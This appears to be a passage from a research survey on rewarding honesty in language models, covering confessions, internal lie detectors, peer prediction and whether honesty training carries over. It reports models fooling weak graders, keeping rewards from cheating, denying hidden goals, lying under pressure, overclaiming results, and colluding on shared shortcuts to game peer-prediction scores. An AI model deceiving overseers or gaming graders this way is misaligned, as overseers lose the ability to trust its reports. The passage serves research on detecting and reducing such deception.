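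Several later projects build on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) uses the reward as background for training models to consider a range of possible answers. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts the Brier score to the words a model uses to state its confidence and proves that the adapted score is still proper. *SanSi* (2026) compares a reward of this kind with training directly on the correct answers. The reward led to lower calibration error in all three runs (0.064 to 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100) and about the same accuracy.

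The charge depends on an answer key that the model can't influence, so this design passes the test wherever an answer key exists. Without one, developers can't compute the charge.

### A separate report on the model's own conduct

In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed rewarding honesty in a separate message, which they call a *confession*. After the model answers, it is given a second prompt to list the instructions it should have followed, say how well it followed each one, and mention anything it was unsure about. Another language model grades the confession for accuracy. The grade is used only to train the confession and doesn't affect the reward for the original answer.

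This separation removes an obvious reason to hide a fault. In an essay that Willison (2026) quotes, four of the OpenAI researchers compare confessions to an anonymous tip line. A model that has cheated can get a reward for confessing and keep the reward it got by cheating.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes OpenAI's results as having low false negative rates, meaning that models seldom misbehaved without admitting it. In one experiment, a model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and a weak grader scored its answers. At first, the grader caught about half the wrong answers. It caught fewer as the model learned to fool it, but the share of wrong answers that the model admitted in its confessions rose to about 100%.

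The main objection is that a confession is itself a message, and its grader may reward how it reads rather than whether it is true. OpenAI's researchers found that their grader tended to favor longer confessions. On some tests, trained models also became slightly more likely to confess to faults they hadn't committed. To guard against this problem, the researchers measured success with a different prompt, which asked whether the confession mentioned one specific fault, so the models probably hadn't just learned what the training grader favored.

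It is harder to show that the training made the models more honest. OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking was already good at confessing before the training, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions in its confessions before or after. The training may only have made its reports more thorough. To separate thoroughness from honesty, the researchers would need a test in which the untrained model conceals its faults.

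A grader that rewards confessions without checking them also rewards false ones. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models would admit to hidden quirks that researchers had trained into them. A comparison model with no such quirk still produced a specific and alarming "confession". The goals it stated shared a theme of maximising engagement and data, but their details depended largely on the question.

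A researcher who blogs as abhishuoza reproduced the method on a small scale and replaced the confession grader with a program that counts words. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to write five sentences of 12 or 18 words and put each sentence's word count in brackets. A smaller model graded the answers and often accepted the bracketed counts as correct. Only 3 to 10% of answers had the required number of words in every sentence, but most answers gave the required numbers in brackets anyway. Over 100 steps of training, the model's confessions became more truthful. Their reward depended on the actual word counts, so a persuasive confession couldn't score higher than an accurate one.

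Confessions stayed honest when a prompt warned the model that failed answers would count against it. When the prompt ordered it to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, only about 3% of its confessions about failed answers were honest. Many of the other false confessions seem to have been mistakes, since they mostly disappeared when abhishuoza told the model to number every word before confessing. But the request for word counts prompted the trick with the brackets, and the model may not have realised that its numbers were wrong. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether models confess to deliberate cheating.

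Joglekar and colleagues train the same network to answer and to confess. *Split Personality Training* instead puts the honest reporter in a small add-on to the network, which is switched off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't change the main model's behaviour. Training the reporter still requires honest examples or a grader that can recognise them.

### Scores from inside the model

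Researchers can also train a detector to estimate from a model's internal activity whether the model is lying, and reward the model for statements the detector accepts. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that the results depend on the detector's accuracy and the training conditions.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would reward sincerity rather than truth, so an assistant who unknowingly repeated an error from the stock list would get full marks. The score therefore depends on the state only as far as the model's beliefs about the state are accurate.

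The detectors are also difficult to evaluate. Researchers usually test them on models trained to lie, but Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that many such models may not believe that what they say is false. A detector that finds no lie in such a model might be right, so earlier results, good or bad, are hard to interpret. Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 models whose written reasoning confirms what they believe.

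In at least one comparison, simpler methods caught lies better than detectors that read a model's internal activity. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, asked models to classify their own statements as true or false. Given one lie and one truthful statement, a model rated the lie as more suspicious 82% of the time on average. A copy with extra training in honesty did so 88% of the time.

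### Rewarding reports that predict other reports

When there is no answer key, a second reporter can sometimes take its place. Economists call this *peer prediction*. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. They score a report by how much it helps a third model, the *expert*, to predict what another participant will report:

log P(other report | this report) − log P(other report).

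Suppose that half of a shop's jackets are waterproof and two assistants inspect each jacket separately. Each judges correctly 90% of the time. Before hearing from the first assistant, the expert gives a 50% chance that the second will say "waterproof". If the first says "waterproof", that chance rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. With natural logarithms, the first assistant scores ln(0.82/0.5) = 0.49 if the second agrees and −1.02 if he doesn't. The table shows the first assistant's average score in several situations. In the first three, the expert expects both assistants to be honest. In the others, the expert has learned what the assistants actually do.

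| What the assistants report | First assistant's average score |
|---|---|
| Both report what they judge | 0.22 |
| The first reverses his reports, the second is honest | −0.75 |
| The first always says "waterproof", the second is honest | −0.26 |
| Both always say "waterproof" | 0 |
| Both reverse their reports | 0.22 |
| Both say "waterproof" if the jacket is blue, as half are | 0.69 |

If the second assistant is honest, the first does best by being honest too. Qiu and colleagues prove this in general when everyone shares the same expectations, and show that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. If expectations differ, honesty is still approximately the best choice as long as there are enough participants and experts.

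But pooling, where both assistants always say "waterproof", is also an equilibrium. The expert can then predict each report perfectly without hearing the other, so neither assistant gets any reward. Learners may stay there even though honesty would bring a higher reward.

When both assistants reverse their reports, they earn as much as honest ones, because the score measures how closely the reports are related, not which word goes with which state. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a different score and finds the same exception, in which a consistent relabelling of the truth scores as well as the truth. A few questions with known answers would be enough to show which word stands for which state.

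The proof doesn't cover the last row of the table, because it assumes that each report depends only on the participant's own answer to the question. Two assistants who both report the colour always agree, so they earn about three times as much as honest ones. An assistant can't choose his colleague's report, but that report is useful evidence about the jacket only if it depends on whether the jacket is waterproof. Language models trained on similar text may share many such shortcuts and make many of the same mistakes.

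Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, without using the correct answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model was about a sixtieth the size of the Llama model. Having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly worked less well, even though that model was much larger than the expert.

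A weak expert can be an advantage because its predictions depend on the reports. A strong expert can often work out the answer without them, so a good report doesn't improve its predictions much and a bad one does less harm.

The scores were less dependable in other tests. Across 36 pairings of expert and participant, an honest copy of a model outscored a deceptive copy on 44% to 81% of questions. In mathematics, subjects with higher average scores tended to have more accurate answers, with a correlation of 0.80. The correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

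Qiu and colleagues also varied how many of four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored lower than honest ones when only one was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Developers who rely on peer prediction therefore need some other reason to believe most participants are honest.

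### Whether honesty carries over

Apart from peer prediction, these methods reward accurate reports mainly on matters that someone or something can check. Researchers have tested peer prediction only on questions with known answers. But people most need honest reports about matters they can't check, such as a model's own goals or a conclusion that no expert can verify. To find out whether training on checkable matters improves reports on uncheckable ones, researchers have to use facts that they know but keep out of the training.

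In two studies, gains in honesty carried over only partly to new subjects. Damani and colleagues' model was much better calibrated on unfamiliar questions than the model rewarded only for correctness, but its calibration error of 0.21 was seven times as high as on the questions it had trained on. Liang and colleagues trained an assistant only on shopping, then gave it general tests of honesty. Its average score for avoiding made-up statements rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight ratings and fell to 0.43 with immediate ones. A measure of sycophancy changed little, from 0.685 to 0.667.

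Models in use also differ widely in honesty. *K-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on requests from working scientists and recorded *overclaiming*, for example when an agent's summary didn't match the file it had produced. Depending on the model, agents overclaimed in 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments. Two models with almost the same overall quality, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5, had rates of 9.7% and 32.6%. Honesty therefore doesn't come automatically with capability, but *K-Bench* couldn't trace the difference to any particular choice in training.

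*Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested whether training a model to admit factual mistakes would also lead it to admit hidden objectives. In training, the model sometimes gave a wrong answer to a simple question and then admitted the error when asked. Researchers then told it to pursue a secret objective alongside a user's task. When they questioned it, its answers revealed these objectives almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. Before this training, the model lied under the same questioning and scored 0.

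This result seems to depend on an odd feature of the training, which taught the model to make the mistakes as well as admit them. Training it only on the admissions had almost no effect on hidden objectives. The original model already admitted such mistakes every time, so the admissions had no dishonesty to correct.

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic studied five situations in which versions of Claude lie. They trained the models on unrelated examples of honesty under pressure. In one example, a car adviser is instructed to play down safety problems and admits this when a user asks. The training raised the average rate of honest answers in the five situations from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when the prompt also asked for honesty. Training on ordinary text or code helped much less, so the models hadn't just forgotten how to lie.

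Giving the models a separate answering mode trained only for honesty, similar in spirit to a confession, didn't clearly work better than general honesty training. The models sometimes lied in this mode too, and training it also made their ordinary answers more honest. Both honesty and dishonesty seem to spread between the modes. This is an encouraging sign that honesty training can carry over, but a problem for anyone who wants one mode to stay honest while other rewards distort the rest of the models' answers.

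Combining training with prompting brought the honesty rate to about 80% or more in three of the five situations. It worked least well on a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Honesty training alone raised that model's rate to 36%, compared with 10% for prompting alone. Wang and colleagues don't know how high the rate could go, because they aren't sure how much the model knows about its own goal.
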